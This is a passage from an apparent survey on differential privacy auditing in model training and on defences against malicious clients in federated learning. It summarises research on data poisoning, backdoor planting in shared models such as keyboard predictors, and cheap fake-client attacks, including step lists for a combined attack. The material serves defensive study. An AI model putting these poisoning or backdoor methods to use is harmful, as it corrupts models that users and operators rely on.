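Some of the pessimism comes from how the privacy loss is calculated, and designers can remove it without assuming a weaker attacker. With normally distributed noise, for example, the privacy loss is rarely near ε, but a calculation from ε alone treats that loss as if it could happen every time. Kulynych and colleagues instead use the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections.

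They applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6. The standard calculation allows an attacker's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points, while theirs allows at most 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they report a rise of less than 0.001 points. That seems too low, because a maximum of 52 points implies a rise of at least 0.02 points at this starting probability, and a normal approximation gives about 1 point. A 1-point rise would still leave the success rate far below the roughly 80 percent that the standard calculation allows.

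With this method, designers can add about 20 percent less noise at the same level of risk. In a test that used GPT-2 to classify text sentiment, this raised accuracy from 52 to 70 percent. The calculations still assume that the attacker knows every record but one.

### What an observer of training can see

The standard method for training private models is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the program:

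1. selects a random batch of records;
2. computes each record's gradient, meaning the change to the model that would fit this record better;
3. clips every gradient to a maximum length C;
4. adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation Cσ, and updates the model.

The proof combines the privacy losses from all the training steps, as if the company published the model after each one, though it usually publishes only the last version. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that researchers make this assumption because they don't know how to prove the guarantee otherwise. In federated learning, phones do see intermediate versions, because they download the current model in every round.

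Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, contrast two observers of training. A practical observer sees only the noisy average gradient at each step. The worst-case observer also knows the batch size and the exact sum of everyone else's clipped gradients, and subtracting that sum leaves either pure noise or noise plus the target's gradient. Other people's gradients help hide the target's from the practical observer, but how well they hide it depends on the data, so a general proof can't rely on this protection.

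Ertan and van Dijk proved a lower limit on the noise needed to protect against the worst-case observer. For one pass through the data with M steps, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or the observer gains a substantial advantage. This threshold falls slowly, from 0.27 for 1,000 steps to 0.19 for a million. With less noise than this over 1,000 steps, the observer can achieve an average error rate of at most 28 percent when guessing whether training used a particular record. In their experiments, noise at the threshold reduced model accuracy considerably.

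An error rate of 28 percent corresponds to an ε of about 1, and many designers already accept a higher ε. The result therefore mainly rules out combining strong worst-case privacy with very little noise. It doesn't show how much less the practical observer learns.

### When hiding the intermediate models helps

Hiding the intermediate models can improve privacy because later steps may obscure a record's effect. Suppose a record changes the model in one step, each later step shrinks that change by 1 percent, and every step adds the same amount of fresh noise. After 100 more steps, the change is 37 percent of its original size, and the accumulated noise is 6.6 times that of a single step. The record's effect relative to the noise is then about 18 times smaller in the final model than in the step that used it. A record used in the last step gets no such benefit.

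A similar effect occurs when the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because later steps pull slightly different models back together. Researchers have proved that, under suitable conditions, the privacy loss of the final model eventually stops growing as training continues. For least squares, the usual method of fitting a line, *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) gives formulas for the privacy loss from releasing the last model, several models or their average. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) studies this privacy benefit for methods that train a model without computing gradients directly.

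Neural networks don't have convex losses, and later training steps can preserve or even enlarge an early difference. In *It's Our Loss* (2024), Annamalai constructed a loss function for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together, so hiding the intermediate models doesn't always improve privacy. Other researchers have proved that hiding them helps for some non-convex problems, but only under extra conditions, such as keeping the model's parameters within a bounded region.

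### Measuring the leak

Where there is no proof, researchers can attack the training program and measure how much it leaks. This is called privacy auditing, and a typical audit works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a canary, an unusual record such as a blank or mislabelled image.
2. The auditor trains several hundred models, half of them with the canary.
3. An attack scores each model by how well it fits the canary and guesses that training included it if the score is above a threshold.
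4. Differential privacy requires the rate of correct detections to be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. The two rates therefore give a lower limit on the true ε.

For example, if the attack detects the canary in 60 percent of the models trained with it and raises false alarms for 5 percent of the others, ε must be at least ln(60/5), or about 2.5, ignoring sampling error. With 200 models of each kind, even a perfect attack could directly demonstrate an ε of only about 4, because an attack with a true false alarm rate of nearly 2 percent could still raise no false alarms in 200 trials. Auditors often get higher figures by assuming that the attack's error rates follow the pattern that normally distributed noise would produce.

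Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that some published measurements are also too high because many auditors try several thresholds and report the best result without correcting for the choice. In simulations with a known privacy loss, limits meant to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time were wrong up to 19 percent of the time. Corrected limits for five earlier audits were 5 to 93 percent lower, partly because the corrections are themselves cautious.

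The first four rows below show their recalculated results. The fifth is from *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't correct these figures for the choice of threshold. The last is from *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026).

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Proved ε | Measured ε |
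|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediate models | One record's gradient at each step | 8 | 5.4 |
| First and final model | One record's gradient at each step | 8 | 6.6 |
| Final model | One record and the model's starting weights | 10 | 8.1 |
| Final model | One record | 8 | 1.1 |
| Final model | One record | 10 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Final language model (Pythia-1b) | Nothing; the audit uses random strings already in the data | 5 | 0.09 |

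The audits used different models and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little. But hiding the intermediate models doesn't guarantee a low measured ε, since the second and third attackers came close to the proved bound without seeing them. The low values came from audits in which the attacker could at most add an ordinary record and had no control over the rest of training.

Training hundreds of large language models for one audit is impractical, so some auditors plant many canaries in a single model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) did this with access to the training process and measured an ε that was 63 to 84 percent of the proved value. Audits can also reveal programming errors, because a valid measurement well above the proved ε means the program provides less privacy than was proved.

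### Why a low measurement is weak evidence

A low measured ε may mean that the model is private or that the attack was poor. Modi and colleagues studied a defence that removes unusual records during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reduced the measured ε for one kind of canary from 2.93 to 0, while the proved ε stayed at 10. The model's accuracy barely changed. They conclude that either the true ε is much lower than the theory predicts or existing attacks can't detect the remaining leak.

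An earlier defence called HAMP shows how such trust can fail. HAMP hides how confident a model is in its answers, which many attacks rely on, but a later attack used only the answers. When Modi and colleagues repeated that attack, it identified 28.5 percent of the mislabelled training images with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A proved ε would still have held after the attack was discovered.

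The bound of Swanberg and colleagues holds for any attack, but it depends on p, which someone has to estimate. Suppose the keyboard company worries that its model might reveal six-digit codes that people typed. If every code is equally likely, p is one in a million, and ε = 9.2 limits an attacker's success rate to 1 percent. If a breach at another company then reveals the first four digits, only 100 codes remain possible, and the same ε allows a success rate of up to 99 percent. At ε = 1, the limit would be 2.7 percent.

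The bound also assumes that the targets' secrets are independent. Relatives may share a password or an inherited disease, so one person's record can reveal something about another's.

### Justifying a larger ε

Designers accept a larger ε because it makes models more accurate. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 60 percent with ε near 1, compared with over 80 percent with ε near 8 and more than 99 percent without privacy. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses ε = 8 and describes it as a common choice for fine-tuning language models.

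A better justification than common practice starts from the harm that the designer wants to prevent. If s is the highest acceptable success rate for an attacker, the formula gives

ε = ln(s/(1 − s)) + ln((1 − p)/p).

The designer should set p for the person whose secret is easiest to guess, and allow for outside data the attacker might have or later obtain. This reasoning may justify an ε close to 8 when the secret is a long random string, but not when it is a yes-or-no answer, because p is then often near 1/2.

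The ε must cover everything a person contributed, as with the taxi trips in the first section. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* guarantees an ε of 8 for each prompt, so the ε for someone who contributed three prompts could be as high as 24.

The company can support its case by keeping intermediate models secret and testing the final one with the strongest available attacks. It should publish the proved ε beside any measured value, so readers can see how much of the claimed protection depends on assumptions about attackers. Swanberg and colleagues warn against using their bounds as a general excuse for weaker privacy.

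A company that chooses a large ε gives up any useful worst-case protection for facts that are easy to guess, including whether someone's data was used. If the model was trained on an HIV clinic's records, that fact alone could reveal a diagnosis. The company also can't restore the protection later, because anyone who has a copy of the model can attack it again when new outside data or a better method becomes available.

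## Malicious clients in federated learning: how many are realistic

Anyone whose phone helps train a model can also try to damage it. If the server averages the updates it receives from phones, an attacker with one phone can move the result as far as they like. Researchers have proposed many robust aggregation rules to prevent this, but most reduce accuracy or need more computation, even when nobody attacks. Whether a company needs such a rule depends largely on the share of clients an attacker could control. Researchers have assumed shares from 0.01 percent to 50 percent.

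### Four rules and seven phones

Suppose seven phones each propose a change to one parameter of the keyboard model: 3, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 38. The phone that sends 38 is honest, but its owner writes in a dialect that few others use. An attacker then takes over the first phone and sends −200 instead of 3. The server could combine the values in several ways:

- The median is the middle value.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
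- Krum keeps only the update that is closest to its neighbours. With seven phones and one expected attacker, it adds up each update's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The update of 10 has the lowest total, 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.
- Norm bounding shrinks every update that is longer than a set limit, here 20, and then averages.

| Rule | All phones honest | One phone sends −200 |
|---|---|---|
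| Plain average | 13 | −16 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 |
| Krum | 10 | 10 |
| Norm bounding | 10.4 | 7.1 |

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter of an update separately, while Krum and norm bounding operate on the whole update. Multi-Krum and Bulyan are variants of Krum that keep more of the data. Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them, and Bulyan selects several and then takes a trimmed mean of each parameter.

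An attacker can still do some damage. If they send 200 instead of −200, the trimmed mean drops the 200 and keeps the 38, so it rises from 10 to 16. If they also take over the phone that sent 8 and send 200 from both phones, the trimmed mean rises to 54 if the server drops only one value from each end, while the median is 12. The trimmed mean and Krum work properly only if the server has a good estimate of the number of attackers.

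### Why these rules discard unusual people

Even when every phone was honest, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all gave 10, although the average was 13. The 38 had no more influence than a 13 would have had. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) explain in *ByzFL* that when clients' data differ a lot, robust rules can mistake honest updates for outliers and discard them, making training less effective. The people who lose influence this way may be those the existing model serves worst, such as speakers of a minority language.

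Krum can also select an attacker's update when honest clients fall into separate groups. Suppose three honest phones send 10, three send −10, and an attacker sends 0. The attacker's squared distances to its four nearest neighbours add up to 400, while each honest phone's add up to 500, so Krum selects the attacker's update. It would still do so if that update included a harmful change of up to about 5.7 in a second parameter, which the honest phones leave at zero. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, tested Krum on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with very uneven data on each client. Krum's accuracy averaged 26 to 28 percent across their attacks, worse than the simple median's.

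Some designers reduce the differences between honest updates before applying a robust rule. For example, the server can average each update with its nearest neighbours, or average small random batches of updates. González and colleagues include both methods in their software library. But batching can increase the proportion of contaminated inputs, because one malicious update contaminates its whole batch. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and the server averages random pairs, up to 4 of the 10 pairs are contaminated, just more than Krum's proof allows.

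### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of several rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attackers. The last column shows how the server's work grows with the number of updates, n.

| Rule | Accuracy | Server's work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | n |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | n |
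| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | n log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | n² |
| Median | 84.2% | n log n |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | n² |
| Krum | 46.9% | n² |

Krum does so badly because it uses only one client's update in each round, and that client may have photos of only a few classes. Multi-Krum avoids most of this loss. But with 5,000 phones in a round, both methods compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider too much computation for real systems.

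Whether norm bounding lowers accuracy depends on the limit. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) trained on more uneven CIFAR-10 data and reached 83.7 percent accuracy with a loose limit and 78.9 percent with a strict one. When attackers controlled 10 percent of clients, accuracy fell by 74 points with the loose limit and 37 with the strict one. The median also did worse on this data, reaching 76.1 percent without an attack, while the trimmed mean reached 83.7 percent.

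### The case for assuming far fewer attackers

Studies of this kind of poisoning usually assume that attackers control 20 to 50 percent of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, point out that Gboard has about a billion installations. An attacker would need about 250 million phones to control 25 percent of them.

They propose much lower limits on the share of phones an attacker could compromise in systems with many phones. An attacker who only corrupts the data on phones might reach 0.1 percent of them. An attacker who sends arbitrary updates can do more damage with each phone, but might reach only 0.01 percent because they have to break into each one and stay there.

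They argue that controlling many clients would be expensive. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent an undetected network of hacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's security checks and pay skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Those engineers could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. Someone inside the company might reach far more phones, but would probably control the training server as well, and robust aggregation assumes an honest server.

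The two limits come from surveys of real systems and discussions among experts. They are rough judgements, not measurements of actual attacks. The cost argument also doesn't lead to a fixed percentage, because an attacker pays for each phone and the same percentage means far fewer phones in a small system. At $25 a phone, the hardware alone would cost:

| Phones in the system | 0.01% of them | 0.1% | 10% |
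|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25 | $250 | $25,000 |
| 1 million | $2,500 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $2.5 billion |

Almost no one could control 10 percent of the phones running Gboard, but a government or a large competitor could afford to control 0.01 percent. For an app with 10,000 users, the hardware needed to control 10 percent of clients costs about as much as a car. The low limits on the share of malicious clients are therefore much more convincing for the largest systems than for federated learning in general.

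### What happened at these lower fractions

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, which they divided among 34,000 simulated clients. Purchase contains shopping records, divided among 5,000. With plain averaging, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates from 0.01% |
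|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The robust aggregation rules norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean reduced the damage further. With any of them, both kinds of attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1 percent of clients compromised. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1 percent of clients sending arbitrary updates, the attack did not affect accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and lowered it by less than five points under norm bounding.

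Limiting how much data each client can use was also effective. The data attack mislabels a phone's examples, and more mislabelled data makes the update larger and more harmful. When each attacker could use at most 100 times as much data as an average client, the attack did almost no damage under any of the robust rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences are enough for real systems and question the need for more elaborate ones. Their results support this conclusion for norm bounding against attacks that only try to lower overall accuracy. They also describe plain averaging as highly robust, but their evidence does not support that claim.

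### Why plain averaging is still unsafe

A ten-point loss on FEMNIST is not small. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that even a fall from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent would matter in a real product, because a competitor could benefit. Their figures are also inconsistent, since a later passage gives FEMNIST losses of about 2 points for arbitrary updates and 5 for poisoned data, instead of 10 and 2. For CIFAR-10, 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, and they don't explain how they simulated that.

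The reported accuracy understates the damage because it is the best from any round, so it doesn't fall if the model collapses later. When the server simply averages the updates, the attacker multiplies a harmful update by an enormous number, and the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised phone. A company that tests its model after every round could go back to an earlier version, but would still lose the rest of the training.

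Real systems may also select compromised phones more often than these tests did. If 0.01 percent of clients are compromised and each round uses 50 clients, as in the FEMNIST test, a round includes an attacker about once in 200 rounds on average. A round of 5,000 phones, the upper end of the usual range, includes one 39 percent of the time. The first attack would then come within two or three rounds on average, so even 0.01 percent is too many for plain averaging.

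Norm bounding prevents this collapse and needs hardly any extra computation, so large systems have little reason to omit it. But its protection can weaken late in training. In one test by Mozaffari and colleagues, honest updates shrank below the limit as the model improved, while malicious updates stayed at the limit and gained influence.

### Backdoors are harder to stop

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse for everyone. They chose these because such attacks affect many users and can go unnoticed for a long time. A backdoor affects only a few chosen inputs. For example, it could make a phone keyboard suggest a particular company's name after a certain phrase.

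The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train a corrupted copy of the model and multiply the resulting update by the number of clients in the round, so that it survives averaging. Norm bounding blocks the multiplication, but attackers can still choose inputs that honest clients rarely have, so that few honest updates correct the backdoor. They can also make the backdoor last longer by mainly changing parameters that honest updates rarely affect.

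In their appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an attack on a next-word prediction model trained with plain averaging that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They also note that simply mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, although it does little to lower overall accuracy.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences against 15 attacks. They simulated small groups of clients, such as 20 clients with four attackers. These are some of their average results on CIFAR-10:

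| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks, mostly backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Median | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 72.0% | 46.3% |

Norm bounding and the median helped against untargeted attacks but hardly affected the targeted ones. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most targeted attacks but need the most computing of the rules. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes from its own clean data. It doesn't need most clients to be honest, but the company must have suitable data it can trust.

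In another test, on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10 to 48 percent. Backdoors worked more often, but accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, so a company that only monitors overall accuracy could miss the backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no reliable defence when clients' data differed substantially, which is normal for phones. They criticize Shejwalkar and colleagues for studying only arbitrary updates from small numbers of attackers. The earlier tests included poisoned data and up to 10 percent of clients, so the criticism isn't quite accurate. But Zhang and colleagues' tests used far more attackers than the proposed limits allow, so neither study shows how well backdoors work when attackers control at most 0.1 percent of clients.

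### Fake clients and other later attacks

An attacker may be able to use fake clients instead of real users' phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies keep fake clients out, and say that a company that lets in millions of them should fix its security before using federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that systems such as Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep them out, but warn that apps built on other companies' software may not be able to.

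They estimated prices for both kinds of attacker, assuming that a hacked device costs $1 to rent and that only one in 100 has the target app and its data. A fake client then costs $1 and a compromised real one $100. They also tested a combined attack:

1. The attacker compromises a few real clients and copies their data.
2. They use this data to train a program that generates similar images.
3. They give the generated images to many fake clients.
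4. They use these images to estimate what honest updates look like, and design harmful updates that the server's rule will accept.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the median, when 10 percent of all clients were malicious.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% |
| 112 fake | $112 | 49.0% |
| 1 compromised and 110 fake | $111 | 33.5% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.1% |

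With data from one real client, the fake clients did almost as much harm as 100 compromised ones, at about 1 percent of the cost. With five compromised clients, the combined attack reduced accuracy to 33.5 percent when the fake clients used generated images, but only to 65.1 percent when they used copies of the original images. Multi-Krum rejected fake clients that had no real data, and accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Under the combined attack with five compromised clients, accuracy with Multi-Krum fell by 48 points.

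These results depend heavily on the task. On FEMNIST, the combined attack with 10 percent malicious clients reduced accuracy by only about five points when the server used the median to combine updates. The prices are also low because the system had only 1,000 honest clients. Making 10 percent of Gboard's clients fake would take about 111 million devices, even if Google's checks failed to stop them. In smaller systems, the realistic number of attackers depends mainly on whether the server can distinguish real phones from fake ones.

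*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) presents an attack designed to work under realistic restrictions. Malicious clients use only genuine, correctly labelled data, but repeatedly train on the examples on which the model performs worst. Their updates look normal while the model gradually gets worse on new data. The attack reduced accuracy by 8.98 percent even against the FLTrust defence. But the attacker must replace the part of the training program that selects examples, which requires more control of each phone than corrupting its data does. The paper also allows attackers to control up to 10 percent of clients, 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for poisoned data. It therefore doesn't show that large systems are vulnerable when the share of malicious clients is much smaller.

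### When the clients are hospitals or banks

Federated learning also connects small groups of institutions, usually 2 to 100 of them. One dishonest member makes up 20 percent of a group of five, so the malicious fractions in older studies are not extreme in such groups. A group may also be too small for robust aggregation rules, since tolerating one attacker requires at least five members with Krum and seven with Bulyan.

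Shejwalkar and colleagues consider arbitrary updates unlikely when the clients are institutions, because the institutions have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to persuade an institution to break its contract, or hack it and stay in its systems throughout training. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tested only poisoned data, which they assumed comes from a small share of the institutions' customers or patients. With 50 institutions, the poisoned data had almost no effect, even with plain averaging.

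This test doesn't cover a dishonest institution, which only the argument about contracts rules out. That argument seems reasonable for hospitals that share a research project. It is weaker for competing banks, since one might benefit if the others' models became less accurate.

Discarding outliers is also more harmful in a small group. A hospital with unusual patients may be the only source of data about them, and median aggregation or Krum could exclude its updates in every round. Institutions can avoid some of this harm by verifying one another's software and checking their own data for errors, which a server can't do with data on millions of private phones.

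### Whether AI makes large attacks affordable

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated an attacker's costs in 2021, before AI agents could do much of a skilled programmer's work. If such agents make it cheaper to break into phones and keep control of them, an attacker could afford to control a larger share of the clients.

This would weaken some parts of the cost argument more than others. AI agents can probably do much of the work that Shejwalkar and colleagues assigned to a skilled engineering team, such as analysing an app and adapting malicious code after each update. But they don't make phones cheaper, and an attacker still has to get past the checks that identify genuine devices. Cheaper break-ins would also make bank fraud and ransomware more profitable, so criminals who want money would still have little reason to poison a keyboard model. Governments and competitors may have other motives.

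An attacker would still need to control 100,000 phones to reach 0.01 percent of a system with a billion. Even if AI cut the cost of controlling each phone to a tenth, controlling 10 percent of them would cost $250 million, the earlier estimate for 1 percent. A group of five hospitals is too small to have this protection, since a single malicious hospital is already 20 percent of the clients.

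## Attackers with limited access, knowledge or coordination

The damage an attacker can do depends on more than the number of clients it controls. The attacker may also be unable to send arbitrary updates, see other people's data, or coordinate with other attackers. Designers could assume any of these limits and use weaker defences, but current theory and experiments suggest that each limit protects a system less than one might expect.

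### Poisoned data can be as harmful as arbitrary updates

A client that only poisons its data sends an update that some dataset could have produced, while a Byzantine client can send any update. It seems a system could be more accurate if it only had to withstand poisoned data.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against Byzantine clients is overkill when the real threat is poisoned data. They found that it isn't, at least for training error and a broad class of learning problems. If f of the n clients are attackers, the worst-case error is at least of order

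(f/n) · ζ²/μ,

even if they can only poison their data. Here ζ measures how much honest clients' updates differ from one another, and μ how steeply the loss rises away from the best model. A method that combines the trimmed mean with running averages of each client's updates keeps the error to the same order against arbitrary updates.

Poisoned data does so much harm because the server can't distinguish it from unusual honest data. Suppose the data on 90 of 100 clients favour a value of 0 for some parameter, and the data on the other ten favour 1. If the ten are attackers, the average over honest clients is 0. If the ten are honest and ten of the 90 are attackers, that average is 0.11. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one.

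Farhadkhani and colleagues also considered attackers who corrupt a small share of every client's data. The error then depends on how much the examples within each client's data vary, and no longer on how much clients differ. So when clients differ a lot, as phone users do, the same amount of poisoned data does more harm if it is concentrated in a few clients' data.

### Where arbitrary updates do more harm

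Training error measures how well a model fits its training data, but users need the model to work on new data. In experiments, attackers who send arbitrary updates have often harmed performance on new data more than attackers who poison training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that this gap can reflect a real difference in the attackers' power.

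Stability measures how much a trained model depends on any one training example. Suppose someone replaces one example on one honest client and retrains the model. If the expected loss on every possible test example changes by at most s, then the model's average loss on new data is within s of its average loss on the training data. A smaller s means a more stable algorithm and a better guarantee.

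The analysis focuses on an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f updates that agree best with one another. Attackers add a penalty to s. For convex losses, it grows with the number of training rounds and is proportional to the figures below, leaving out constants:

| Attackers among 100 clients | Poisoned data: f/(n − f) | Arbitrary updates: √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
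| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 48 | 0.92 | 3.46 |

As f approaches half the clients, the penalty for poisoned data approaches 1, while the penalty for arbitrary updates keeps growing with n. Both are large compared with the corresponding figure without attackers, which is one divided by the number of training examples, or 0.0001 for 100 clients with 100 examples each.

The proof for arbitrary updates constructs an attack. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are attackers, the model has one parameter, and honest updates lie between −1 and 1:

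1. Thirty honest clients send 1 and thirty send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1.
2. All 40 attackers send 2.06. The 60 updates that agree best are now those of the attackers and 20 of the honest clients that sent 1, with a variance of only 0.25. SMEA averages these and gets 1.71.
3. Now suppose one example on one honest client had been different. The attackers, who can read every message, notice the difference and send enormous numbers instead.
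4. SMEA discards the enormous numbers and averages the 60 honest updates, which gives almost 0.

A single example therefore changes the result of every round from 1.71 to about 0. Attackers who can only poison their data can't copy this attack. Their updates also have to lie between −1 and 1, and they must choose their data before training starts, so they can't react to what they see.

They can still make SMEA choose different clients. Changing one example may make it replace up to 40 of the 60 updates it averages, each with one that differs by at most 2. This moves the average by up to 40 × 2/60, or 1.33. With the constants included, the values at 40 attackers are 1.71 and 1.33, a smaller gap than in the table.

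### How far the gap matters in practice

The proof requires at least a third of the clients to be attackers. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)) for arbitrary updates from f attackers among n clients, but no matching lower bound. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the penalty is between 0.11 and 0.33, ignoring constants. In simulations with 15 clients, arbitrary updates did more harm than poisoned data for every number of attackers from one to seven, but these simulations used the artificial data from the proofs.

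The share of phones that are malicious is realistically far below a third, so the proven gap has little relevance to a keyboard model. It is more relevant to small groups of institutions, where two dishonest members out of five make up 40 percent.

The proof also assumes that the attackers read all the honest clients' messages and change their behaviour together, so it doesn't establish what arbitrary updates achieve without that knowledge and coordination. The gap also depends on clients reusing a fixed dataset. Boudou and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues found similar errors on new data for both kinds of attack when honest clients draw fresh examples in every round. Phones that train on newly typed text fall somewhere between these two cases.

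A designer can enforce limited access instead of assuming it. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it computed its update from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A client that has to supply such proofs cannot send arbitrary updates, but it can still poison its data before committing to it, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule.

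### Does hiding the data from attackers help?

An attacker who sees the data before corrupting it should be able to do more harm than one who doesn't. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) compares these two kinds of attackers. An adaptive attacker looks at the sample and then corrupts a limited share of it. An oblivious attacker knows the distribution the data come from but must decide how to corrupt them before the sample is drawn.

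In one of their examples, a program tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and answers yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adaptive attacker who may change 1 percent of the tosses can always force a yes, because changing at most 50 is enough. An oblivious attacker can only bias the coin slightly, and the probability of a yes stays at about 1 percent.

Random subsampling removes the adaptive attacker's advantage:

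1. The program collects many more data points than it needs.
2. The attacker looks at all of them and corrupts the permitted share.
3. The program picks a random subset of the size it originally needed and uses only that.

With a million tosses, the adaptive attacker can change 10,000 of them but can't control how many heads end up in a random subset of 10,000, so the probability of a yes falls back to about 1 percent.

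Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works against attackers who add data points, and conjectured that it works against other kinds of corruption too. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved this for all the kinds of corruption covered by their general definition. If the original program needs n data points, the new one needs to collect at most on the order of

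n⁴ · (ln d)²/τ⁴

points. Here d is the number of values an attacker could give each data point, counting its original value, and τ is the largest acceptable difference in the probability of any outcome.

This is polynomial in n, which theorists usually consider a modest increase, but the numbers can be enormous. For n = 1,000, d = 2 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 quadrillion data points, ignoring constants. This figure is only an upper limit, and subsampling may work with far fewer.

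Some increase is unavoidable, however. Suppose the task is to estimate how many different values a source can produce, out of a million possible ones. An oblivious attacker who deletes data leaves the task solvable with roughly 1,000 samples, because the number of repeated values reveals the answer. An adaptive attacker can find the few repeats and delete them, so the task then takes roughly a million samples. (Both figures leave out logarithmic factors.)

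Many common methods need no extra data to be about as robust to adaptive attackers as to oblivious ones. Blanc and colleagues proved this for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages. To their knowledge, every statistical algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial corruption could be written in this form.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private doesn't make an algorithm much more robust. But their oblivious attacker, who can't see the dataset, still knows the algorithm and the distribution of honest data. Their theorem therefore doesn't show how much a company gains by hiding its aggregation rule, or how much harm an attacker can do without knowing what typical data look like. It also requires a finite number of possible data values. Blanc and Valiant cite a later counterexample with infinitely many values, where a task is solvable against oblivious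 attackers but not against adaptive ones.

Using the construction in federated learning would also require a change in procedure. The server normally selects phones before they train, so an attacker on a selected phone knows that its update will count. For subsampling to work as in the theorem, the server would have to collect many more updates than it needs and then choose among them.

### What attackers gain by coordinating

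Attackers who coordinate can pool their honest updates to estimate what a normal update looks like and how much updates vary. They can then judge how far they can deviate before a robust aggregation rule rejects them. If 25 attackers with similar data pool their estimates, the error is about a fifth of what each would have alone. They can also send nearly identical updates to exploit rules such as Krum that favour updates with close neighbours.

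*Power to the Clients* (2025) describes how attackers can also divide a backdoor into parts that each look harmless, or alternate between honest and malicious behaviour to build up a good reputation. Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, point out that an attacker who takes part in one round can cooperate with another who takes part in a later round. Limiting the number of attackers in each round therefore doesn't rule out collusion.

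To shift a simple average, attackers mainly need to agree on a direction. *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for averages under local differential privacy, any combination of false reports has the same effect as one whose reports all lie on the same side of the true value. Reports that push in opposite directions cancel out. If 100 attackers each choose a direction at random, their combined effect is typically that of ten attackers who agree.

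Attackers may not need to communicate with one another to push in the same direction. Du and colleagues mention businesses that hired workers online to post fake five-star reviews. The workers didn't need to know one another, because the businesses told them all to push the rating up.

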